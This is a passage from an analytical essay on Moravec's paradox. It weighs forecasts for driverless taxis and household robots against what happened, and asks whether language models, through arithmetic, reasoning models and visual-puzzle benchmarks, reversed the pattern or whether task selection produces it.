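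In January, Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help once every few miles. The California figures in Hubbard suggest they need it much less often. Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles. This could understate how often the cars need help, because they may also ask for advice without stopping. But a taxi that needs help every couple of hundred miles is much closer to driverless than one that needs it on every trip, so I'd count the milestone as met, with an error of −8 years or earlier for Brooks.

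Brooks also wrote in January 2026 that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the US, and that Tesla was not on the way to a real service. His dismissal of Tesla now looks premature. By October its taxis had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor on board, roughly an eightieth of Waymo's total, and by November they were running unsupervised in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla's own forecasts were far less accurate than Brooks's. In April 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

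### What held the cars back

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that Google's cars were driving on public roads more than 15 years ago. Their perception was evidently good enough for ordinary traffic, but it took until 2024 for rides to become available in several cities.

Much of that time went into reliability. Human drivers in the independent study crashed 4.06 times per million miles, or about once every 246,000 miles, so a car that drives for a month without trouble has proved very little. A standard rule of thumb is that after *N* miles with no crashes, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*N*. To show that a car beats 4.06 per million miles, a company therefore needs about

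3 / 4.06 = 0.74 million miles

without a single crash. For a kind of crash that is a hundred times rarer, it needs 74 million miles. If engineers change the software along the way, some of those miles no longer count for much.

Reliability and perception overlap as causes, since a car that fails to detect a pedestrian once in a million miles has a perception problem too. But some failures have little to do with perception. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Waymo had programmed them to treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm. They sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

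Another failure happened outside Brooks's house, on a steep, narrow street where a delivery truck had stopped with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, while Brooks made it back up by walking toward it. He thinks the car never saw the delivery driver, which would be a failure of perception. He also thinks any human driver would have realized that the truck wasn't going to move and would have turned around. That judgment takes common sense about an open domain, which doesn't clearly belong on either side of Moravec's division.

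Cost has slowed expansion as well. Waymo saves a driver's wages but pays people to give remote advice, clean the cars and plug them in. It also pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard.

Regulators caused some delay too. General Motors asked the federal government for permission to develop cars without steering wheels, and Emerj reported that the company would get no decision before 2020. In California, Waymo needed the state's approval in August 2026 before it could expand across 18 counties. But regulation can't explain most of the forecast errors. In 2015 Musk predicted that the technology would be ready in 2018 and that approval would take another one to three years. Tesla still put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat when it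 opened its taxi service in June 2025, seven years after Musk's date for the technology.

### Moravec's own forecasts

In his 1991 essay, Moravec described four generations of robots, about ten years apart. The first would get around on flat ground, rough terrain and stairs, and handle most objects. The second would learn from programs that acted like pleasure and pain, so a robot that kept banging its elbow while chopping beef would gradually switch to the other hand. The third would rehearse a job in simulation before trying it, and the fourth would add humanlike reasoning.

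| Forecast | Date given | Status at the end of 2026 | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: general-purpose robot (1991) | 2000–2010 | Unmet | More than +16 |
| Second generation: trainable like a small mammal (1991) | 2010–2020 | Unmet | More than +6 |
| Third generation: perhaps as smart as a monkey (1991) | 2020–2030 | Unmet | Not yet due |
| Fourth generation: most human abilities (1991) | 2030–2040 | Unmet | Not yet due |
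| Reasoning programs "quite superhuman" (1991) | About 2031 | Met in mathematics, on a generous reading | About −5 |
| Hardware to match the brain in cheap machines (1998) | 2020s | Roughly met | About 0 |
| Person-sized robots that do simple chores (1999) | 2010 | Unmet | More than +16 |

Moravec himself was too optimistic about robots. In one essay he forecast dates for both reasoning and handling objects. His forecast for handling objects was at least 16 years too early, while his forecast for reasoning (see the row on reasoning) was, if anything, too cautious. He made the errors the common account predicts, even though he already knew that perception and movement were the hard part. The comparison is loose, because "quite superhuman" is vague and he was writing about reasoning programs in general, not mathematics.

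Moravec's hardware forecasts improved over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could match the brain's computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about 20 years, with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to reach that level, which he put at 100 trillion operations a second, in the 2020s. He was about right, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at about $1,600, can do around 80 trillion.

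Faster computers did not produce the robots Moravec expected. He thought a first-generation robot would need a billion operations a second, and by 2004 a company was building self-navigating vehicles with about that much computing power on board. He had once compared this much power to a reptile's brain, but by then he compared it to a guppy's.

In a 1991 essay, Moravec wrote that he thought robots mainly lacked computing power. Laboratories already had a wheeled machine that climbed stairs, a three-fingered hand that could hold bolts and eggs, and a system that found parts in a jumble. These systems were slow, and he inferred that a computer a thousand times as fast would turn them into a useful robot. But he also warned that new approaches to robotics produce simple demonstrations and then make little progress on real problems.

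Moravec later predicted simpler chores for household robots but kept the same date. In 1991 he predicted that some first-generation robots would cook gourmet meals. *Rise of the Robots* (1999) predicted that robots with the minds of lizards would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage by 2010. The Roomba was vacuuming floors by 2002, but it is a small disc that does only that job. In *Robots, After All* (2003), Moravec still wrote that machines capable of manual work "finally seem within reach".

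### Walking and handling things

Robots' mobility has improved much faster than their dexterity. Humanoids now dance and turn somersaults. Moravec originally used a one-year-old's perception and mobility as his comparison. A one-year-old can barely walk, so if the comparison is taken literally, robots have probably passed the mobility part.

Brooks is less impressed, because the robots perform these routines on hard floors and have practiced each one for those conditions. Unlike a four-year-old, a humanoid can't walk into a strange house, climb the stairs and open a door with an unfamiliar handle. A towel or a sheet of cardboard on the floor may be enough to make it slip. In his view, robots have mastered walking only in something close to a closed domain.

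Handling objects is much less advanced. Brooks writes that in humanoid companies' videos, the robot usually just pinches an object, and too slowly to be useful. The companies had shown no robot that could grasp something it can't see, or handle several small things at once with one hand, as people do. The videos show robots working on their own, but he says a person operates the robot remotely at every live demonstration.

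Even a robot with better hands would have to be very reliable. Suppose a job takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 96% of the time, independently of the others. It then finishes the whole job only

0.96<sup>10</sup> = 66%

of the time. Factories can cope with this if a person is standing nearby, but then they still have to pay the person.

A household robot would also have to work in unfamiliar homes. By January 2026, Brooks had seen no laboratory demonstration of a household robot that could cross a cluttered home with even a single step in it. Some small wheeled robots navigate houses well, but they can't handle steps. He also notes that companies planning to put humanoids in customers' homes intended to have a person operate them remotely. A robot's success rate in such a home would partly reflect the operator's skill.

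### Whether robots now beat the forecasts

Driverless taxis have started to beat cautious forecasts, including Brooks's date of 2032 and Waymo's own plan. According to Brooks, Waymo planned at the start of 2026 to be in ten US cities by the end of the year. It was in 14 by September. By mid-October anyone could hail a ride in three of the new ones, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Driverless services would still have to expand to more than three times as many cities during 2027 to prove Brooks wrong about 50 cities.

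Nothing similar has happened with robot hands. The laundry robot that experts expected in the early 2020s still doesn't exist, and even Brooks thinks he was too hopeful about package delivery. The only clear improvement he reports is that suction grippers have become much better at picking items out of jumbled piles. They avoid most of the difficulty of grasping because the cup bends to fit the object and the robot has no fingers to control.

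Even with better hands, humanoid robots would face other obstacles. Industrial robots must have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. Many humanoids also run for only minutes on a battery.

Forecasts for robots over the next ten years differ as widely as forecasts for self-driving cars once did. The chief executive of one humanoid robot company expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households by 2030. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

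## Have language models reversed the paradox?

The *reversal claim* is that language models made formerly hard tasks, such as fluent language, easy and formerly easy ones, such as exact logic, hard. It is based on the fact that computers have held fluent conversations since 2022, while robots are only now learning to fold a towel. The first fluent models also made arithmetic mistakes that a pocket calculator would not make.

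The economist Autor (2024) stated the claim most clearly. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, he wrote that ordinary programs follow explicit rules faultlessly but can't do tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, and that AI's capabilities are "precisely the inverse". He thought AI was "not trustworthy with facts and numbers" but "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge".

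Autor had Polanyi's paradox in mind, that people know more than they can tell. His examples of tacit knowledge were making a persuasive argument, telling a joke, riding a bicycle, and recognizing an adult's face in a baby photograph. A language model can write the argument, but it can't ride the bicycle. For language models to have reversed Moravec's paradox completely, three things would have to be true:

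- Fluent language and common sense became easy for machines.
- Exact arithmetic and logic became hard.
- Perception and movement became easy.

Other writers have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for the view that language models are no exception to Moravec's paradox, since they fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at much harder ones. In *On logic and generative AI* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker finds it ironic that Google's Gemini does impressive intellectual work but misses obvious things about the physical world, and the other replies that this is Moravec's paradox.

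People can disagree about whether language models have reversed the paradox because the tasks that Moravec said were easy for machines were both formal and hard for people. A sum like 7 + 2 × 3 is formal but easy for people. If a model gets it wrong, one person can say that logic has become hard for machines, and another can say that machines still fail at what people find easy. Both descriptions fit the error, so it doesn't show whether the paradox has reversed.

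### Language and common sense

The claim about language was true by early 2023. In *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023), Ernest Davis wrote that language models' purely linguistic abilities were in many respects "extraordinary and flawless". The models could write essays of several paragraphs that often read like the work of a capable human writer.

Davis was more reserved about common sense. He called language models the most powerful and general publicly available technology for it, but "certainly not reliable". *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) gives scores for three of OpenAI's models, released between 2020 and 2022, on four multiple-choice tests:

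| Test | What it covers | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday facts | 38% | 81% | 74% | 88.9% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 22% | 65% | 73% | 89.3% |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 46% | 78% | 78% | 92.1% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 48% | 77% | 78% | 94.5% |

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the last three tests. OpenAI hadn't trained it to follow instructions, so it may have had more common sense than these scores suggest. ChatGPT was still 14 to 17 points behind people on every test. The gap was only slightly larger on physical tasks than on the others, so these tests give little support to the idea that models trained on text are especially bad at understanding the physical world.

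Applying common sense over hundreds of steps is harder. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had chatbots play Zork, a 1977 game in which the player explores an underground empire by typing commands. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 points out of 350. ChatGPT kept going back to a mailbox it had already emptied. Gerrits connects these failures to Moravec's paradox, but the paradox is about tasks that people find easy. Zork is difficult for people too, and the experiment included no human players for comparison.

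### Why a text predictor gets sums wrong

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, got every two-digit addition right after seeing a few examples. Its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and it solved only 21.3% of problems that combined two operations on one-digit numbers. Davis wrote in the published version of *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* that as of May 2023 no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems.

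The difficulty with arithmetic was specific to programs that answer by predicting text, while a spreadsheet in 2023 added as accurately as ever. The difficulty has several causes.

**There are too many sums to memorize.** There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a large collection of text could contain most of them. There are 90,000 × 90,000 = 8.1 billion ways to add one five-digit number to another, so the model needs a method that works on sums that were not in its training text.

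**The model writes the answer from left to right, but carrying goes from right to left.** For example:

4,738 + 5,261 = 9,999

4,738 + 5,262 = 10,000

Changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. A model that writes the answer immediately must choose the first digit before writing down any of the carries that determine it.

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 one-digit multiplications, plus the additions. A model that answers without writing out its working has to do all this in the few steps it takes to write the product. Most people couldn't multiply such numbers without written working either.

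A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which may contain several digits or letters. This makes it harder to line up the digits of two numbers, and it is one reason models couldn't count the r's in "strawberry".

Models had similar problems with logic. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) tested leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on versions of a simple puzzle. Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is one more than Alice has, because Alice is his sister too. The models often failed. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo's *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* reported in August 2024 that models still struggled with some easy arithmetic, even though they could do some hard arithmetic.

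### Working, tools and reinforcement

The simplest fix is to have the model write out its working. To add 4,738 and 5,262, it can write that 8 + 2 = 10, put down the 0 and carry the 1, then do the next column. Each step is a sum it has memorized, and it can read the carried digit back from its own text. According to Gerrits, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues showed that writing out the steps improves models' arithmetic.

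Generating several workings and taking the most common answer improved results further. A comment on Language Log's *LLMs can't reason?* quotes researchers who found that this raised performance by "a striking margin" on arithmetic and common sense. Suppose each working has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Then a majority of five workings will be right 68% of the time. The most common answer will be right more often than that if the wrong workings disagree with each other.

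Developers also gave models tools. A model that can call a calculator or run a short program only has to set up the problem and copy the numbers correctly. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite Toolformer, a model that taught itself to use such tools, as an example of tools making models perform much better. The network itself may be no better at sums, since the tool does the arithmetic, but users care whether the whole system gets the answer right.

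The largest change came from reinforcement learning. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to work through a problem before answering. During training, the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the model becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of working that led to correct ones. This method suits arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming because their answers are easy to check.

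OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI, the model scored among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics Olympiad and ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems.

Errors build up over a long calculation as they do over a robot's ten-step job. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake rises from 37% to 90%. So a model can go from usually failing to usually succeeding without any change in how it reasons.

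The claim that exact arithmetic and logic are hard for language models was therefore roughly true from 2020 until late 2024. Autor made this claim seven months before o1 appeared. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad twenty-six months after Davis's remark about elementary word problems. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks, as the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions.

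Anyone who treated the weakness as permanent would have made poor forecasts. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 may have made this mistake, since their predicted dates for AI proving publishable theorems didn't change after they saw ChatGPT.

### Simple problems that reasoning models still got wrong

Language models had improved by 2025 but still struggled with some simple reasoning tasks. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge et al., 2025) tested models up to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems that can be lengthened without making any single step harder, such as counting words, evaluating logical formulas, and planning trips between cities.

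On one task, models had to count how often a letter appeared in a short passage, with five tries per problem. OpenAI's o1 got every problem right, while GPT-4o got 15%. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model like o1, got 5% or less. But o1's accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more different words in passages of at least 2,000 words. Malek and colleagues call such tasks tedious but straightforward for people. Many people would probably lose count on the long passages too, so these are weaker evidence of a difference between people and machines than the short ones.

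The results of their other test are harder to explain by length. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers to make the answer obvious. One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between the counts of any two colors by 0 or 3. Two of the counts would have to reach zero, so the difference between them would have to start as a multiple of 3, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

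The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles did badly on the easy ones, often because they reused reasoning from the harder version. All the models did better when the researchers kept the logic of the easy version but changed the story, for instance to football fans who switch teams.

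These models could do the logic, but familiar wording caused them to make mistakes. In Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why*, the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama suggests that when ChatGPT gets logic right, it shows only that "there was a lot of that logic out there in the training data". That may explain the results on the chameleon puzzle, but it can't explain how models have since solved previously unsolved problems, because no training text contained the solutions.

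### Comparing different tasks in the same models

We can only tell whether perception is harder for machines than reasoning by testing the same models on both.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes the broadest comparison. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*: how long a task takes a person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Apart from an adjustment for lucky guesses, it assumes that the chance of success depends on the task's length like this:

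chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* measures how quickly longer tasks become harder. METR's typical value corresponds to a *k* of about 0.87. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed at 50% of 100-minute tasks, 35% of 200-minute tasks and 98% of one-minute tasks.

METR applied this method to existing benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, competition mathematics and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer through its screen or a web browser.

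This looks like Moravec's paradox, since clicking the right button is easy for people. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, about 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But poor visual perception doesn't fully explain the results, because models also had short horizons on WebArena, a test that lets them read a web page's underlying structure as text.

The gap on these computer tasks didn't last. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, people score about 73% on OSWorld and typically take 112 seconds per task, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. By the end of 2025, the best score had risen to 72.6%, about the same as people's.

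METR found no general weakness in perception either. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes, compared with 81.7% for videos under two minutes. Video length hardly affected difficulty, so METR didn't calculate a time horizon. Self-driving improved most slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. However, METR used data from Tesla, which wasn't the best system, as Waymo was already running driverless taxis in several cities.

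METR warns that most of its estimates are noisy and that some of the human times are guesses. The comparison would also be hard to repeat now, because METR's software tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR still expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to make people exert effort in experiments. Each model saw a picture of each task and tried it 20 times.

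| Task | What the model had to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Number pairs | Find the two numbers in a 4 × 4 grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding | Turn seven digits into letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Sequences | Give the next number | 90.0% |
| Distorted text | Copy 12 distorted characters | 77.4% |
| Symbols | Copy nine symbols and spaces exactly | 37.0% |
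| Counting zeros | Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Sudoku | Fill in a 6 × 6 grid | 25.0% |

GPT-3 had been poor at addition, but even the cheapest models now added without error. Belotti and colleagues point out that tasks economists consider demanding, such as addition, were easy for the models, while visual search was hard.

Sudoku doesn't fit that pattern, because it is a formal task and had the lowest average score. The researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and a model may reach that limit before it finishes a Sudoku. Counting zeros doesn't fit well under perception either. A model that adds perfectly from a picture can read digits, so its problem is more likely keeping track of 150 of them. The best model for each task scored 85% on Sudoku, 85% on counting zeros and 75% on copying symbols, so the averages reflect the performance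 of cheap models as much as what AI can do.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on understanding other people's minds, using 8,513 multiple-choice questions about short written scenes. Trained graduate students had answered the questions independently, and the researchers revised or dropped any that caused disagreement. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions and desires. On questions about what another person could perceive, the median score was about 20%.

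Tong and colleagues take this as a possible sign of Moravec's paradox. But the models read the scenes as text, so they were reasoning about what someone could see without seeing anything themselves. The score is also below the 25% that guessing would get with four options, so something about the questions must have drawn models toward particular wrong answers. The researchers also required answers without written working, the condition under which earlier models had failed at arithmetic. Models might do much better if they could work out in writing who is standing where before answering.

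### Visual puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles, devised by the researcher François Chollet, were the best-known example of something people could do and AI couldn't. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

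The contest systems had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entry that used an open model and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its agents wrote small programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples. They treated a visual puzzle as a programming problem, the kind of task language models are best at.

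ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple games with no instructions, all of which people can solve. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI's researchers, given what the model could do in mathematics. They found that the official test setup discarded its reasoning between moves. When they let the model keep that reasoning and condense long histories, its score tripled. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

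ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar difference in September. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could reuse its earlier reasoning. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the same kind of setup.

For a few months, a model could prove a famous conjecture but not play a simple puzzle game, largely because it kept losing its notes. Being able to write things down and read them back had also made the difference in arithmetic. These games don't test perception in Moravec's sense, because a program can describe a colored grid exactly as a table of numbers, while a camera pointed at a cluttered kitchen provides no such exact description of the scene.

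### Perception and movement

Language models did not make perception easy. Programs learned to recognize objects in photographs about ten years before ChatGPT appeared. Today's models accept pictures as well as text. They read printed digits and follow long videos well, but are uneven at visual counting and exact copying.

Language models haven't made movement easy either. They can now control robots to some extent, but no robot can do a laundry worker's job. *On logic and generative AI* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world, not through language. If he is right, training on more text won't be enough to teach robots physical work. This part of the paradox, which concerned Moravec most, has not reversed.

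### Whether language was ever on the hard side

Since it was Pinker, not Moravec, who added language to the paradox, fluent chatbots are evidence against Pinker's version and say little about Moravec's.

Erdil counts language as a recent skill and places its difficulty between that of chess and muscle control. He thinks people naively rank chess as the hardest of the three and muscle control as the easiest, when the true order is the reverse. Machines have followed his order, mastering chess first and conversation later, and they still can't match people's hands. But he wrote in December 2024, when the dates for chess and conversation were already known.

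The answer also depends on what "easy" means. Language has become easy in the sense that machines can now handle it well, but it still takes far more computation than arithmetic. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers, while a fluent language model needs data-center processors and more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Measured by computation, language was harder than arithmetic even in the years when language models wrote good essays but got sums wrong.

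## Does the pattern depend on which tasks are counted?

Asking whether language models have reversed Moravec's paradox assumes that there was a pattern to reverse, which Narayanan doubts. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he argues that the paradox has never been tested and mostly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. If so, forecasters can't use it to predict which problems AI will solve next.

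### The missing tasks

Narayanan's proposed test, plotting how hard tasks are for people against how hard they are for AI, requires someone to choose the tasks. He gives examples of all four combinations:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Identifying hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts; building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy |

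Researchers care about soccer because people can play it and machines can't yet, so it is a good test of progress. Companies invest in web search because it is very useful. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, like tic-tac-toe, get little attention even though programmers solve thousands of them, and hardly anyone works on tasks that are hard for both, like building Dyson spheres. If people discuss only tasks like soccer and web search, they will conclude that machines are good at whatever people are bad at.

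Narayanan also counts "NP-complete" problems, which include some kinds of route planning, as hard for both people and machines. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of these problems without the work growing enormously as the cases get bigger. This example is weaker than the others, because whether a task is hard depends partly on what counts as success. Computers find very good routes through thousands of stops, which no person could do by hand, so route planning is hard for a machine only if it must always find the best route. As Narayanan says, researchers work on easier, approximate versions instead.

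A small example shows how much the missing tasks could matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each combination. Knowing that a task is hard for people then says nothing about whether it is hard for machines, so the correlation is zero. Now suppose researchers discuss all 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only 5 of the 25 that are easy for both and 5 of the 25 that are hard for both:

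| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 5 | 25 |
| **Hard for people** | 25 | 5 |

Half of the 60 remaining tasks are hard for people, and half are hard for machines. In that case the correlation is simply the share of tasks on which the two agree minus the share on which they differ:

10/60 − 50/60 = −0.67.

This apparently strong support for the paradox comes entirely from the missing tasks. The same selection could even make a positive correlation look negative. If people and machines agreed on 80 of the original 100 tasks, split evenly between easy and hard, the true correlation would be +0.6. Keeping only a fifth of those 80 would leave 16 agreements and 20 differences, for a correlation of −0.11.

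The example shows only that selection could produce the pattern. Nobody knows how many tasks of each kind there are, or even how to count them. Tic-tac-toe, for instance, could count as one task or as a separate task for every size of board.

### Memorable cases

Some people on internet forums make a similar argument but attribute the pattern to memory rather than research interests. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A machine that beats a chess grandmaster but can't pick up the pieces makes a better story than one that can add 3 and 4, as any child can, so it comes to mind more easily. On this view, a task's difficulty for people is largely unrelated to its difficulty for machines, rather than inversely related.

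Research interests can also influence what machines can do. Angry Birds may have remained unbeaten only because few people at well-funded labs cared about it. Merely forgetting a task, by contrast, doesn't make it harder for machines.

The list of memorable examples also changes. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox and stopped after the breakthrough in object recognition. Once machines can recognize a cat, the task is easy for both people and machines and is no longer interesting. The paradox holds for its current examples because people have dropped the ones that stopped fitting.

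### What Newell called a myth

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) traced the idea to a split between two groups of researchers in the decade after 1955. One group wrote programs that manipulated symbols and worked on games, proofs and puzzles. The other built systems based on continuous quantities, often modeled on nerves, and worked on recognizing printed characters, speech and images. Each group chose the tasks that best suited its methods.

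The symbolic researchers, who became the AI community, thought recognition was intellectually trivial compared with their own problems. According to Newell, "just because of that, a myth grew up" that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals were very hard. The two groups ended up in different university departments. In 1971, the organizers of the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

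It isn't clear what Newell was denying. He may have meant that reasoning was not easier to automate than recognition, though he didn't compare the two, and he agreed that early AI programs couldn't do the "presumably trivial" tasks that make up common sense. Or he may have objected to the conclusion he mentions next, that recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving only an add-on. Accepting that conclusion would have meant dismissing most of his own career, and he warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history.

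His essay contains evidence against the claim that reasoning was easy. In the late 1960s, many researchers expected programs that prove theorems to become the core of AI. Within a few years the programs had reached their limits, and real mathematics "seemed as far away as ever". Early AI had succeeded only at the kinds of reasoning that suited its programs.

The split didn't last, as AI researchers returned to vision in 1965 and three laboratories soon began large robotics projects. By the time Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, AI researchers had been working on both kinds of problem for two decades. Newell's account may explain how the idea began, but it can't explain why roboticists like Moravec, who had tried to build machines that see, came to believe it.

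### Why selection doesn't explain the forecast errors

Selecting tasks can create a correlation between human and machine difficulty, but it doesn't by itself create a pattern in forecast errors. Suppose the organizers of a survey deliberately include only tasks on which people and machines differ, so that the correlation on their list is −1. Respondents who know how hard each task is for machines, like the invented forecaster Carl, will still make errors that average about zero. If machines master one type of task earlier than forecast and another type later, the forecasters must have misjudged the two types in opposite directions.

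The AI Impacts survey's organizers fixed its list of 32 tasks in 2016, so they couldn't have chosen mathematics because machines would master it sooner than forecast, or laundry because machines would take longer. The list included some tasks that are hard for both people and machines, such as writing a bestseller. It had none that were already easy for both, because there is nothing to forecast about a task machines can already do.

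The people who write a list of tasks can skew it even if they fix it in advance. Only three of the 32 tasks involved robots, and the evidence that manipulation came late rests on two of them, laundry and LEGO. If the organizers had added a robot backflip and picking items from a bin with a suction cup, physical tasks might have had a mixed record. Some of the game tasks were also unusual, such as those for Go and Atari, which limited how much the AI could practice. The errors on these tasks may not be typical of all games or physical work.

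Researchers' lists of tasks for AI agents are skewed. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to the occupations in O\*NET, the US government database that Frey and Osborne used. Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management got 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check.

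Only two of the 43 benchmarks were about physical work, partly because Wang and colleagues were looking for tests of software agents. The shortage of management and legal tasks is better evidence of skew. This skew also differs from the one Narayanan describes, toward tasks that interest researchers, since an interesting task can still be left out if nobody can grade it cheaply.

### Whether the link is absent or obscured

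Erdil thinks the same tasks should tend to be hard for people and machines, because brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways. In his view, this correlation is "obscured" because natural selection improved some human abilities far more than others. For example, people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s.

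If Erdil is right, the correlation should reappear among tasks of the same kind, because evolution has prepared people about equally well for all of them. Several studies of puzzles have found this:

- **Five kinds of puzzle.** *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared which arithmetic, maze, rook-placing, Minesweeper and Sudoku puzzles were hardest. The average correlation between people and a model was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. The models agreed with each other about as well, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.72.
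- **Spelling Bee.** In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle of the New York Times word game, the correlations were weaker, from 0.28 to 0.42.
- **Dutch word puzzles.** *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on items that more people got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed.

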